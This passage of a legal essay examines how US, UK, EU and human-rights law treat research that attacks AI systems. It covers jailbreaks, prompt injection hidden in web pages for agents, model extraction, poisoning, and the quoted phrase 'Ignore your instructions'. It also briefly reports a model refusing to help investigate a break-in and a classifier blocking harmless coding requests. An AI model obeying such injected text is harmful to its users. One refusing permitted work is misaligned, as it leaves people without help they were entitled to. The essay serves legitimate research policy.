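Siva Kumar and colleagues examined the main attacks one by one, using a hypothetical paying customer of an image-recognition service. The customer can send queries and see the answers but knows nothing about the model's internals. The service's terms, based on Google's, forbid reverse engineering, disruption and derivative works.

| Attack | Exceeds access if only technical barriers count | Exceeds access if terms of service count | Causes "damage" |
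|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | No | No | No |
| Model extraction | No | Possibly | No |
| Inferring private training data | No | Possibly | No |
| Making the model do a task it wasn't built for | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning the model through user feedback | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Tampering with a model that others download | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Exploiting a bug in the surrounding software | Yes | Yes | Yes |

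Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower reading, and in *Van Buren* it mostly did, so the first column is now the better guide. Oddly, that reading makes the law most lenient towards attacks on the model itself, whose flaws vendors often can't fully fix, and harshest towards attacks on ordinary software bugs, which coordinated disclosure handles best. Someone who tests for the kind of bug Parameter found therefore depends heavily on the vendor having invited such tests.

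#### Model extraction

A customer who copies a model through its interface sends ordinary queries and draws conclusions from the answers. This bypasses no technical barrier, and the original model works as well as before. Under the broader reading, though, a court might have called this reverse engineering the "source code" or creating a derivative work, both of which the hypothetical terms forbid.

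Carlini and colleagues avoided the question by getting OpenAI's permission before they extracted anything from its models. Other researchers would be wise to do the same, because politicians have become much more worried about copying. Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes a proposal for NIST to help counter foreign campaigns to copy leading American models. One sponsor argued that such copying rewards stealing over innovation. The proposal isn't aimed at researchers who measure how much of a model leaks, but in either case a vendor may see only an account sending a very large number of systematic queries.

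#### Jailbreaks

In 2024 three of the same researchers, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, wrote about chatbots in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* They count jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, "direct" because the user types the attack into the model's own input box. The case is easy if the user has broken in without an account, and good intentions are no defence, because the only intent that matters in law is the intent to get in.

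Most researchers have an account, so the question is whether a jailbreak takes them into another "area" of the system. Albert and colleagues find support for two answers in *Van Buren*. Some passages describe exceeding access as entering a place where one isn't allowed, which a user who only types into the chat box doesn't do. That user resembles a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into telling him a secret. Other passages refer only to obtaining information that is off limits, so getting past a safety filter might be enough. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not certain.

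The case for liability looks stronger for some jailbreaks than for others. A prompt that makes a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions, or someone's details from the training data, obtains existing information that the vendor meant to keep back. But if a user gets the chatbot to write an insulting poem, the text didn't exist until they asked for it, so it's hard to say which closed area it came from. Albert and colleagues also suggest that if a language model is just a powerful database, it may have no separate areas, and that this would widen liability. It seems more likely to narrow it, because a user who is allowed into the only area has no closed area to enter.

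Ido Kilovaty argued the opposite in Lawfare in May 2024, saying that manipulating an AI system can be a cybercrime. The best support for this view is an analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's view that SQL injection is "unauthorized and illegal" because it abuses the form's intended function and violates norms about how people may get information from a server. But it is much harder to call giving a chatbot an instruction a break-in, because its input box exists to receive instructions in plain language, while a web form asks for something like a name.

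Vendors may still call deceptive prompting hacking. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms of use. A researcher with less money than the Times might not want to risk a court case over the same accusation.

#### Prompt injection through other people's agents

When an attacker hides instructions in a web page and someone else's AI agent reads them, the person accessing the computer is an innocent user who is unaware of them. Albert and colleagues think this makes liability for unauthorised access much less likely, and Cornell Policy Review describes a gap where the attack succeeds although nobody technically exceeds their access. The Perplexity ruling may widen this gap because it attributes an agent's visits to its user. Prosecutors could reply that the attacker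 used the victim as a tool, but Albert and colleagues regard this as a novel theory that courts might not accept.

The CFAA's rules on access fit poorly with the ethics of testing. They may treat jailbreaking a chatbot from one's own account more harshly than planting a prompt injection on a public page. Yet the injection can affect strangers who never agreed to it, while the jailbreak affects almost nobody until the researcher publishes.

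#### Damage and loss

The ban on causing damage applies even to people who have an account on the system. Courts have generally held that leaking information isn't damage, because the system still works, but anything that makes the system work less well can count as damage. In *Pulte Homes*, a union's flood of calls and emails qualified because it reduced a company's ability to use its phones and computers.

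For AI research, the legal risk comes from tests that slow a service down, poison a model, or change what other users see. An odd answer that appears only in the researcher's own conversation is unlikely to carry that risk. Even when other users see bad answers, it may be hard to prove that an attack caused them, because these models also behave unexpectedly without being attacked.

Victims can also claim for loss, which includes the cost of investigating and responding to an intrusion. They generally need at least $5,000 in losses to sue on that basis, which is not hard to reach once a company has called in its security team. Albert and colleagues note that the Supreme Court suggested limiting such losses to technological harms.

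#### Publishing the attack

Companies have occasionally tried to stretch the ban on damage to cover publication. In 2008 the Boston transit authority sued three MIT students who planned a conference talk on how to ride the subway free. It argued that the talk would transmit information that could damage its computers, much the same theory that prosecutors had used against McDanel. Before the case settled, a judge said this reading was probably wrong, because the law lists "information" alongside technical terms such as "code" and "command". But an earlier court order had already stopped the talk.

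Albert and colleagues think that the First Amendment might also protect someone who types a plain English prompt, and that a ban broad enough to cover a phrase like "Ignore your instructions" would be hard to justify. But a court could find that such a prompt works like computer code, and earlier decisions have let governments restrict what code does more than they can restrict ordinary speech. The First Amendment argument fits a paper that describes an attack better than it fits the attack itself.

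### What the Justice Department has promised

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy covers researchers who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a vulnerability, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that type of product or its users safer. Someone who finds a vulnerability and demands money to keep quiet doesn't qualify, even if they call it research.

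Under the policy, breaking an access rule in terms of service is also not enough by itself for a federal charge. Examples include embellishing a dating profile and using a false name on a social network. The Department wants to focus on people who had no authorisation at all, or who knowingly went into a part of a computer that was closed to them, such as another user's email.

The Hacktron researchers did something close to that last example when they took over OpenAI employees' accounts. They would presumably rely on the good-faith exception and point to how little they touched. A prosecutor would then have to decide whether they had designed the test to avoid harm, and must consult the Department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge. If the specialists advise against charging, the prosecutor must also tell the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes needs approval.

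This protection is real, but it binds only federal prosecutors. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that it doesn't affect state laws or private lawsuits under the CFAA. A vendor can therefore sue over a test that the government has declined to prosecute. In a case like Cathedral's, the suppliers whose software the agents exploited might sue even if Anthropic did not. Albert and colleagues note that the Department can also withdraw the policy at any time.

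### Copyright law and digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids people to get around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. Lexmark and a maker of garage-door openers both sued competitors under this section and lost. Security researchers worry about the section because they often have to get past a device's protection to examine its software.

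Every three years the Copyright Office reviews requests for exemptions. One exemption covers good-faith security research, and the Justice Department borrowed its definition of good faith. According to *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research*, the exemption applies to devices that researchers own and possess, and to testing outside live systems. It therefore suits research on a robot at home much better than research on a hosted service such as ChatGPT.

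In the review that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a further exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department supported the idea, but the Copyright Office recommended against it and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice. The Office recognised that the research was important but found that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from vendors' terms and control of their own platforms, so an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't remove them.

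That reasoning is hard to fault legally. Someone who types a jailbreak into a chat box has already logged in with the vendor's permission, and it isn't clear that they have bypassed any protection on copyrighted software. The refusal therefore changed little for most prompt-based research. It matters more to someone who wants to break encryption to examine a model inside a product, especially if they study bias, because the existing exemption is for security research.

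The current exemptions run until October 2027. If this round follows the previous timetable, requests for new ones would have been due in August 2026, more than a year before the decision. A new request for AI research would need better evidence that digital locks obstruct the research. Even if it succeeded, it would protect only people who bypass the locks, because the Office cannot exempt those who distribute tools for doing so.

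### Terms of service and account bans

In its answer, the Copyright Office pointed back to contracts, which pose the most immediate risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws it examined. A company can sue a researcher for breach of contract, but closing the researcher's account is much cheaper.

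A company can end a research project by banning the researcher's account, even if it would be unlikely to win a lawsuit. Testing a leading chatbot usually requires an account, and researchers can't see other people's conversations, whereas social media researchers can often read public posts without logging in. Some researchers have lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A ban does even more harm to people who depend on the same account for other work.

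Longpre and colleagues describe how this changes what researchers study and share. Some wait for others to go first, then copy whatever didn't get those researchers into trouble. Some choose tamer problems, such as attacks that produce text instead of disturbing images. Others share their results only with close contacts, so the wider public hears late or not at all. These observations come from informal discussions among Longpre, his co-authors and their colleagues. They are good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common the problems are.

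Vendors have a reason for strict terms. They can't verify users' intentions, and a rule against asking for bomb instructions would be useless if everyone could claim to be testing it. Siva Kumar and colleagues reply that such terms mostly deter honest researchers, since attackers ignore them, and so may be a form of "security theater". They also argue that vendors who can't rely on their terms will have more reason to build proper technical defences. Their argument is persuasive about threats to sue, but less so about bans, which slow down attackers by forcing them to keep creating new accounts.

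Researchers who create false accounts to avoid a ban, or to see how a system treats different kinds of people, could be accused of fraud even if their access is lawful under *Van Buren*. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, examine research methods that a court might see as deception. They think fraud law deserves more attention than it has had, because the risks from the CFAA, section 1201 and terms of service are now better understood and in some respects much smaller.

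### Britain, the European Union and countries with a defence

US laws aren't directly enforceable abroad, but appearing to break them can still be a problem for researchers in other countries, according to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic's guide for security researchers (2024). Researchers may also have to consider the law where they live and the law where the vendor is based.

#### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

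Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. It has no public-interest defence for research. The Act requires consent to access "of the kind in question", so a prosecutor could argue more easily than under *Van Buren* that permission to chat is not permission to attack. The Act also covers people who supply a tool believing that it is likely to help somebody commit an offence. That could worry anyone who publishes a working exploit, because they would find it hard to deny knowing that criminals might download it.

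In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a legal defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, as long as they meet certain safeguards. *Above the Parapets*, a mid-2026 post from disclose.io, still listed the reform as a commitment and urged readers to keep campaigning. The promise may make prosecutors more cautious, but a defendant can't rely on it in court. If the safeguards limit the defence to people who find "vulnerabilities", it may not help a researcher who studies sycophancy or bias.

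#### European rules

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right when it involves getting past a security measure, though they may leave out minor cases. It doesn't require a defence for researchers. A recital in the more recent Cyber Resilience Act urges governments to address the legal risks that vulnerability researchers face, as far as national law allows. Recitals are the explanatory part of an EU law, so this one doesn't oblige any country to act.

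*Accepted Practices* lists four members that have protected researchers through legislation: Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal. Dutch researchers, though, have long relied mainly on guidance to prosecutors, which is closer to the American approach. These protections usually apply to prosecution but not to lawsuits.

Belgium has one of the clearest schemes. Researchers don't need the owner's permission, but they must not intend harm and must do only what is necessary to prove the vulnerability exists. They must send a first notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding it, and a full report within 72 hours. They also need the centre's agreement before publishing.

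Under the last condition, if the vendor stalls and the centre sides with it, the researcher can't publish without losing the protection. This is a serious drawback because it removes the threat that Schneier thought made vendors act. But the centre already has the report and can pressure the vendor directly. This may be better than a private agreement with a company that wants silence, though it depends on an official body being willing to allow publication.

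Portugal added a defence for security researchers to its cybercrime law in December 2025. To qualify, researchers must report at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and can't seek any financial benefit beyond their normal pay. They must also delete the data they obtained within ten days of the fix. The defence doesn't cover denial-of-service attacks or social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access. Talking a chatbot into misbehaving presumably isn't social engineering, because no person is tricked, but a cautious researcher would check with a lawyer.

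Both schemes suit planned website tests by people who know the rules. They work less well for people like requilence, who came across what looked like a data leak and can't be expected to know about a 24-hour deadline. *Accepted Practices* argues that any exemption should cover accidental discoverers. This seems especially important for chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people with no interest in security use them.

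### How the law affects researchers in practice

Few of these cases reach a verdict, so court decisions contain little evidence of how the law affects researchers. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the US and UK who had run into legal risk, and eight lawyers and other professionals who had helped researchers in trouble. The 36 researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2026 and totalled 54 hours.

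In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), participants described dropping projects, withdrawing talks, hiding results and avoiding whole fields because of legal risk. They cited contract law as a source of that risk by far the most often, followed by the CFAA, US copyright law, defamation, the Computer Misuse Act and fraud. This fits the Copyright Office's view that terms of service are the bigger obstacle.

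A legal threat can intimidate a researcher even when the argument behind it is weak. One participant who received threats as a graduate student couldn't eat and lost weight. Researchers who hired their own lawyers were mostly glad they had, and one lawyer said vendors often backed down once a lawyer appeared. University lawyers were less dependable, because their job is to protect the university. People who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt safer in industry. Independent researchers may have neither kind of support, although coordinated disclosure most needs to encourage them.

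The most worrying finding is that some people keep the vulnerabilities they find to themselves because they are afraid to report them. Three participants said that strangers had offered them large sums for their collections and their silence. One admitted seriously considering an offer that could have paid for their whole family to move to a safer neighbourhood, but said they hadn't sold. A law meant to stop hacking can therefore leave vulnerabilities unfixed, in collections that the people most likely to misuse them may try to buy.

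#### What the interviews can't show

Park and Thomas chose participants because they had experienced legal risk, so their study can't show what share of researchers give up a project. It also can't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking, because it recorded participants' impressions of the trend and didn't measure it. The interviews show that stockpiling happens, which is bad in itself, but they don't show how common it is, so *Above the Parapets* goes too far when it says that stockpiling is happening "at scale".

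Many of the incidents probably predate *Van Buren* and the 2022 charging policy, and they come from computer science generally, so they don't provide a figure for AI research today. Participants may also blame the law for a decision that had several causes. On the other hand, researchers who left the field or signed a settlement that stops them talking are probably harder to recruit, so the study could miss some of the worst cases.

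Abandoning a project is also not always a loss. If legal advice had stopped somebody from running the scan that crashes insulin pumps, the law would have worked as intended. Showing that chilling effects do more harm than good would require evaluating the abandoned projects as well as counting them. Still, several participants described withholding reports of vulnerabilities they had already found. Any harm from the testing had already happened by then, so fear of the law only prevented the benefit of reporting.

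### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies solve much of this themselves by promising researchers two safe harbours. The legal one would protect good-faith researchers from being sued if they followed the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, and the technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. They wanted both to cover conventional security bugs and broader safety research, including attempts to get a model to break its usage policy. More than 350 researchers and other experts signed an open letter supporting the idea.

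A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder for a company to make than a promise not to sue them. The company can decide whether to sue after it has read the paper and knows what the researcher did. But it has to decide whether to suspend an account while somebody is asking for instructions to make a nerve agent, when it can see only the prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or that the company could offer a transparent appeal to people whose accounts it had suspended.

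#### What companies have adopted

Companies have done more to protect researchers from lawsuits than from account suspensions. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to take legal action against people who follow their disclosure policies. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a broader framework. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the framework is voluntary and covers research on safety and other unexpected behaviour as well as security. Companies that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorised, not sue over it, and give researchers limited exemptions from their terms.

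Under the CFAA the vendor decides who has permission, so a company that authorises research in advance settles the main question that Albert and colleagues couldn't answer. But a vendor can authorise testing only of its own systems, not a supplier's, and its promise doesn't bind prosecutors or customers. A promise tied to a bounty programme may also come with a non-disclosure agreement that takes away the researcher's freedom to publish.

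It has been harder to persuade developers to offer the technical safe harbour. Transluce is willing to skip advance notice when a developer has no safe harbour, which gives companies a small incentive to offer one. This works only for evaluators whom developers want to hear from early, so an unknown student with a closed account has no similar leverage.

#### Whether it would protect bad actors

A legal safe harbour would do little to protect criminals who call themselves researchers. It applies only to people who follow the rules, and someone who sells stolen data or threatens the vendor has plainly broken them. Terms of service weren't stopping such people anyway. The real arguments will be about whether researchers followed the rules closely enough, as in the Cathedral dispute, where Anthropic accused the company of not fully following its bounty rules. If the safe harbour's conditions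 were vague, a researcher in that position wouldn't know whether it still applied.

The worry is more justified for account suspensions. If a company stopped suspending anyone who mentioned research, criminals would claim to be doing research. Asking universities to vouch for people would prevent that, but it favours those with the right connections, a problem Longpre and colleagues themselves criticise in companies' existing access programmes. Appeals are fairer to outsiders and carry less risk, because the suspension stays in place during the review. But they are slow, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to pay staff to hear them.

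The best arrangement is probably for companies to promise not to sue anyone who follows clear rules, offer everyone a prompt appeal, and reserve advance exemptions for people testing the most dangerous subjects, where a false claim could do the most harm. A company that refuses even to promise not to sue is keeping a threat that adds very little protection against criminals and mainly deters honest people.

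### Ten state AI bills without a safe harbour

Legislators could make such promises binding, but American states haven't done so in their main AI laws. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), an August review by disclose.io, examined bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills typically require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or contains a safe harbour for authorised security work that uses a leading AI model.

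These bills matter more to people who use AI to test other systems than to people who attack the AI itself, though many researchers now do both. Disclose.io expects the bills to affect researchers through AI developers. A company with a legal duty to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and most of the bills give it no reason to check whether the user has permission. A Michigan bill counts any catastrophic attack "conducted by or assisted by" a model and does not distinguish between a criminal and a tester hired by the system's owner.

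The bills apply only to disasters, with thresholds such as 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, and no ordinary security test comes near these figures. Disclose.io accepts this but infers that developers will restrict any ability that could in theory lead to such a disaster. This effect would be hard to separate from the restrictions developers were already imposing. For example, Anthropic's model refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in because of Anthropic's own safeguards, and the new classifier that blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests came from a dispute with the federal government.

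Connecticut's law has the best wording so far. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation granted, that impairs data or a system, so a test the owner has approved isn't an attack. The California-style laws cover attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That excludes a person directing each step but might include an approved test by an agent working alone. Even Connecticut's definition doesn't forbid a developer to block the tester or close their account. It also doesn't protect someone who tests a system without the owner's permission, however careful they are and however much the public needs to know the result.

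## The right to science and the duty to disclose

Human rights law might protect a careful researcher who tests a system without permission, even if no statute does. The legal scholar Ot van Daalen argued in 2022 that states must recognise a right to look for vulnerabilities, and that people who use this right have a duty to disclose what they find. He relies partly on freedom of expression and partly on the right to science, which most governments have accepted in a treaty but largely neglected.

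### Where the right comes from

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gave everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) put a version of this right into a treaty. Its Article 15 gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom that scientific research needs.

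In *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the Covenant, concluded that the right to enjoy the benefits of science includes doing science, even for amateurs. This matters for security research because a right only to enjoy benefits seems closer to a right to vaccines than a right to attack chatbots. The Committee pointed out that the French, Spanish and Russian versions of the Declaration use a word meaning "participate" where the English has "share". Besson (2023), in *Anticipation under the human right to science*, similarly writes that the Declaration created a right to take part in science, which the Covenant reduced to a passive right to receive its products.

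Two European texts protect research more directly, though neither was written with hackers in mind.

| Text | What it protects | Whom it binds | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, Article 27 | Taking part in science and sharing its benefits | Nobody directly, since it isn't a treaty | Political pressure |
| Covenant, Article 15 | Enjoying the benefits of science; freedom of research | The 173 states that have ratified it | Reports to the Committee; individual complaints against states that have separately agreed to allow them |
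| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 13 | Freedom of scientific research; academic freedom | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law | National courts and the EU's Court of Justice |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 10 | Freedom to receive and pass on information and ideas | The 46 members of the Council of Europe | National courts, then binding judgments from the European Court of Human Rights |

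The table omits General Comment 25 because it interprets the Covenant and isn't binding. *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, by Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann, says the comment's influence therefore depends on whether governments and courts consider it legitimate. The Committee maintains that people can enforce the right to science in court, but Besson observes that state practice has never caught up with the right.

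A European researcher facing prosecution would therefore do better to start with Article 10 or Article 13 and use the General Comment to help interpret them. Article 13 has some force, since the Court of Justice relied on it, among other provisions, when it ruled against Hungary's restrictions on foreign universities in 2020. The United States signed the Covenant but never ratified it, which is a serious gap because so many of the leading AI companies are American.

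### Van Daalen's argument

Van Daalen's reasoning in *In defense of offense* goes roughly like this:

1. Security is a repeating cycle of making and breaking, in which people find weaknesses and fix them.
2. Breaking a system to find its weaknesses is therefore a necessary kind of research.
3. EU rules aren't built around this cycle. Some of the research is illegal, and doubts about the rest discourage people from doing it. Meanwhile, some people use their findings to attack instead of helping others defend themselves.
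4. The right to science and freedom of expression require states to deal with both problems, so states must recognise a right to research vulnerabilities.
5. Researchers who use this right have a duty to disclose their findings in a way that strengthens security.

The right to science is meant to solve the first problem in step 3, and the duty to disclose is meant to solve the second. In his doctoral thesis, *Making and breaking with science and conscience* (2022), van Daalen calls for a "radical overhaul" of the rules to make it easier to break security measures, as long as people use the results to improve security.

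Park and Thomas's later interviews support the point about discouragement, at least for the US and UK. The other steps are claims about what human rights law requires, and each needs testing. Van Daalen wrote about information security in general, and the General Comment discusses AI mainly as a possible cause of discrimination or job loss. Applying either text to jailbreaks extends it beyond its original scope.

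### Whether hacking counts as science

The Committee uses UNESCO's definition of science as an organised attempt to understand causes and relationships through objective study, in which researchers check findings by sharing them and their data, and through peer review. It adds that knowledge counts as science only if it rests on critical inquiry and others can test it. The International Science Council's *The right to participate in and benefit from science* explicitly includes computer science and engineering, and holds that everyone has the right.

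Hacking can easily meet this definition. A company claims its product is secure, and a researcher tries to prove it wrong. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* calls ethical hacking a "counter proof" to such claims, which is close to what philosophers of science mean by falsification. *Hunting for vulnerabilities* (Rampášek, Andraško and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the right to science should protect security research.

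If we extend this to AI, a test like FAR.AI's, with a fixed definition of a universal jailbreak and a cost for finding one, is clearly science. A screenshot of one strange answer is much less scientific, because nobody else can check how often the model gives that answer or what caused it. The person who posts it still has freedom of expression. Someone who finds an exploit and sells it to a buyer who wants it kept secret may be very skilled, but shares nothing that others can check.

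The definition doesn't depend on where somebody works, but some legal protections and permissions do. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers access large platforms' internal data if they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and explain in advance why they need the data. Rampášek and Mesarčík (2025), in *Rethinking Cybersecurity Research Governance*, think this process suits the study of society-wide risks better than it suits adversarial testing, which is useful partly because it is unpredictable.

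They also describe work that such vetting would probably miss. In 2021 Alex Birsan, an independent researcher, uploaded packages to public code repositories and gave them the same names as packages that Apple, Microsoft, Tesla and other companies used internally. The companies' build systems installed his packages automatically, which let him run code inside their networks. He then reported the problem. If everyone has a right to do science, a protection that covers only university staff is too narrow.

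### Whether the right reaches a company's systems

Human rights treaties bind states, not companies such as OpenAI. But the Committee thinks states must also stop private parties from interfering with the right, for example by using their investments to restrict researchers' freedom. It wants states to make large technology companies check how their activities affect human rights, and to regulate multinationals' conduct abroad. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* that companies have their own responsibility to respect these rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The principles aren't a treaty, though, and a researcher can't sue a company just for ignoring them.

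None of this requires a company to let strangers test its product. The most useful passage in the General Comment says that researchers have, in principle, a right to publish their results, and that states should ensure any contract restricting this right is reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest. A bug bounty agreement that makes a researcher wait for a fix would probably meet that standard, but one that forbids publication forever probably wouldn't.

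But that passage helps only researchers who already have results. The General Comment also protects researchers' freedom to choose their methods, but that freedom doesn't entitle an astronomer to use someone else's telescope without asking.

A public chatbot differs from a private telescope in two ways. First, the vendor already lets in anyone with an account, so the researcher wants only to ask questions that the terms forbid. Second, nobody can buy a copy of a hosted model and test it at home, so a vendor that bans testing on its servers can prevent outsiders from learning how the model behaves. These seem like good reasons for a government to limit such bans by law, but they don't show that a researcher may ignore the terms before such a law exists.

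### How far privacy and property limit the right

Article 4 of the Covenant allows states to limit the right to science by law, as long as the limit is compatible with the nature of the right and serves only "the general welfare in a democratic society". The Committee adds that states must choose the least restrictive measure that would work.

Donders and Plozza (2023), in *Look before you leap*, explain that the law must be accessible and its effects foreseeable. If a hacking law is so vague that specialists can't tell whether it covers AI jailbreaks, a researcher could challenge it on that ground before anyone weighs the competing interests.

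They also found that the drafters deliberately left national security, public order and the rights of others out of Article 4, because they didn't consider these good reasons to limit access to things like food and health care. A strict reading would make it hard for a state to restrict research just to protect a company's property. Donders and Plozza think states could still rely on security or on other people's privacy. That seems right, since otherwise people could avoid every privacy rule by calling their work science. Article 10 of the European Convention avoids the problem by expressly listing such aims.

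The Committee accepts limits on the content of research less readily than limits on the research process, which may be necessary to protect the people affected and their right to consent. This distinction corresponds fairly well to the one between publishing and testing.

A law against reading strangers' AI chats limits the process. The state could easily justify it because it protects privacy and researchers can often prove the same vulnerability with test accounts. The Hacktron team would struggle to defend taking over real employees' accounts if a less intrusive test would have shown the same thing. A law against publishing any jailbreak would limit content, and the state would have to explain why keeping only the most dangerous prompts private wasn't enough. Belgium's rule that researchers need official agreement before they publish has a similar problem. It may be defensible while a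 fix is on the way, but the national centre would need a strong reason to keep refusing after that.

Property is a weaker reason than privacy to restrict tests of a hosted chatbot. A researcher who sends a few thousand prompts from a paid account uses only what the vendor has sold. The vendor has a much stronger objection if the test slows the service down or corrupts the model.

### Whether a freedom can carry a duty to disclose

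The last step in van Daalen's argument is the least obvious. People who have freedom of speech don't have to speak, and a chemist who doesn't publish her results hasn't violated anybody's rights. The General Comment gives scientists a right to publish but no general duty to do so.

A duty to disclose might be based on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which freedom of expression carries "duties and responsibilities". Donders and Plozza note that a UN treaty on civil and political rights has similar wording, and suggest that it could also apply to scientists' behaviour. But in both treaties, the phrase introduces the reasons for which a state may restrict expression. The phrase helps explain why a parliament could impose a duty to disclose, but doesn't itself impose one.

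The duty to disclose might also follow from the definition of science. If science involves sharing findings, people who hoard vulnerabilities aren't doing science and can't claim the right to it. But this makes disclosure a condition of being protected by that right, so someone who doesn't need the protection could still keep quiet.

Users' rights come closer to supporting a duty to disclose. The Committee thinks information about the risks of technology should be accessible to everyone without discrimination, and a researcher who knows that a chatbot leaks private messages has such information. However, users hold this right against the state, not against the researcher.

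The rules on limiting the right to science offer a better argument for a duty to disclose. A state has good reason to restrict break-ins, but it must use the least restrictive measure that protects people. Letting researchers look for vulnerabilities on condition that they report them is less restrictive than a ban, and may well protect people better. A state can therefore make disclosure a condition of exemption from its hacking laws.

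This reconstruction reaches a weaker conclusion than van Daalen does, because it makes the duty part of a bargain between researchers and the state. Someone who attacks an open-weight model on their own computer usually needs no exemption, so they would have no legal duty to report what they found, although they might have a moral one.

#### What the duty would require

The duty Van Daalen describes is to disclose in a way that strengthens security, which doesn't necessarily mean telling the vendor first. This flexibility is useful for AI because different flaws call for different kinds of disclosure. If a researcher finds a jailbreak for an open-weight model, for instance, a warning that leaves out the prompt could be enough.

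The wording of the duty causes trouble when the system's owner is the threat, as when a researcher discovers a pattern that hides protesters from a government's cameras. She has to report it if the duty is to protect the security of systems, but probably shouldn't if the duty is to protect the security of the people whose information is at stake. The second reading fits a human rights argument better, but a statute would have to state it clearly.

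A duty to disclose could also force people to incriminate themselves. Where unauthorised access is a crime with no defence for researchers, anyone who honestly reports a flaw found that way admits to an offence. A parliament that created the duty but not the right would give people another reason to say nothing, as some of Park and Thomas's participants already do.

Rampášek and colleagues want EU law to combine mandatory procedures for coordinated disclosure with legal exemptions for ethical research. So far the EU has done more about the procedures than the exemptions. Rules adopted in 2024 make digital infrastructure companies set up ways to handle vulnerability reports, but don't explicitly protect the people who send them.

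### States' duty to prevent harm from science

Donders and Plozza argue that the right to science also protects people against the harmful effects of science. If a state knows, or should know, that research may endanger the public or violate somebody's rights, it may have to limit the researchers' freedom. The state must make a reasonable effort to prevent harm, but it doesn't have to prevent all of it.

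According to Besson, a state is responsible only if it could have foreseen the harm and done something about it. Human rights law usually also requires the danger to be real and immediate. She thinks the duty comes from within the right to science, and isn't just a limit imposed by other rights, such as the right to life. On this view, the main thing to protect is science itself. A good example, though not one of hers, is the experiment in which a team secretly sent vulnerable code to open-source projects. Even if the code never harmed a user, the experiment damaged the trust that later researchers depend on.

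These duties could give governments an excuse to control research, a risk that worried the drafters of the Universal Declaration. The Soviet Union proposed that science must serve progress, democracy and peace. Most delegations rejected this because they thought states would use it to interfere. According to Donders and Plozza, the drafters seem to have thought that science should be free but that states could direct its results towards good ends.

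Van Daalen similarly argues in *Developing a human rights compatible governance framework for quantum computing* (2024) that states must let research flourish even when it carries significant risks for society, and should regulate undesirable uses of the technology instead. The Committee also applies the precautionary principle more readily to the uses of research than to research itself. Under this principle, states act against serious dangers before the science is certain.

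The line is easy to draw for quantum computers because turning a paper into a working machine takes years. A published exploit may already be usable in an attack, so the line there is much harder to draw.

Even so, the two sides probably disagree less about AI than they seem to. Both could let a researcher test a model, and both could accept a ban on publishing a prompt that gives real help with biological weapons when the vendor has no fix. Donders and Plozza reject blanket state control of research, especially censorship. They also want a shared burden of proof, in which the state has to justify its restriction and people who want to use a technology have to show that its possible harms are within acceptable limits.

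For AI, that second burden should fall on vendors as well as researchers. A chatbot is an application of science, and any government can foresee that it will have dangerous flaws. A government that lets the vendor forbid outside testing gives up one of the cheapest ways of finding those flaws. An outsider found the leak in Grok, for instance. Donders and Plozza don't draw this conclusion about AI vendors, but their reasoning supports a right to look for flaws at least as well as it supports limits on publishing them.

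### Exploit code as protected speech in the United States

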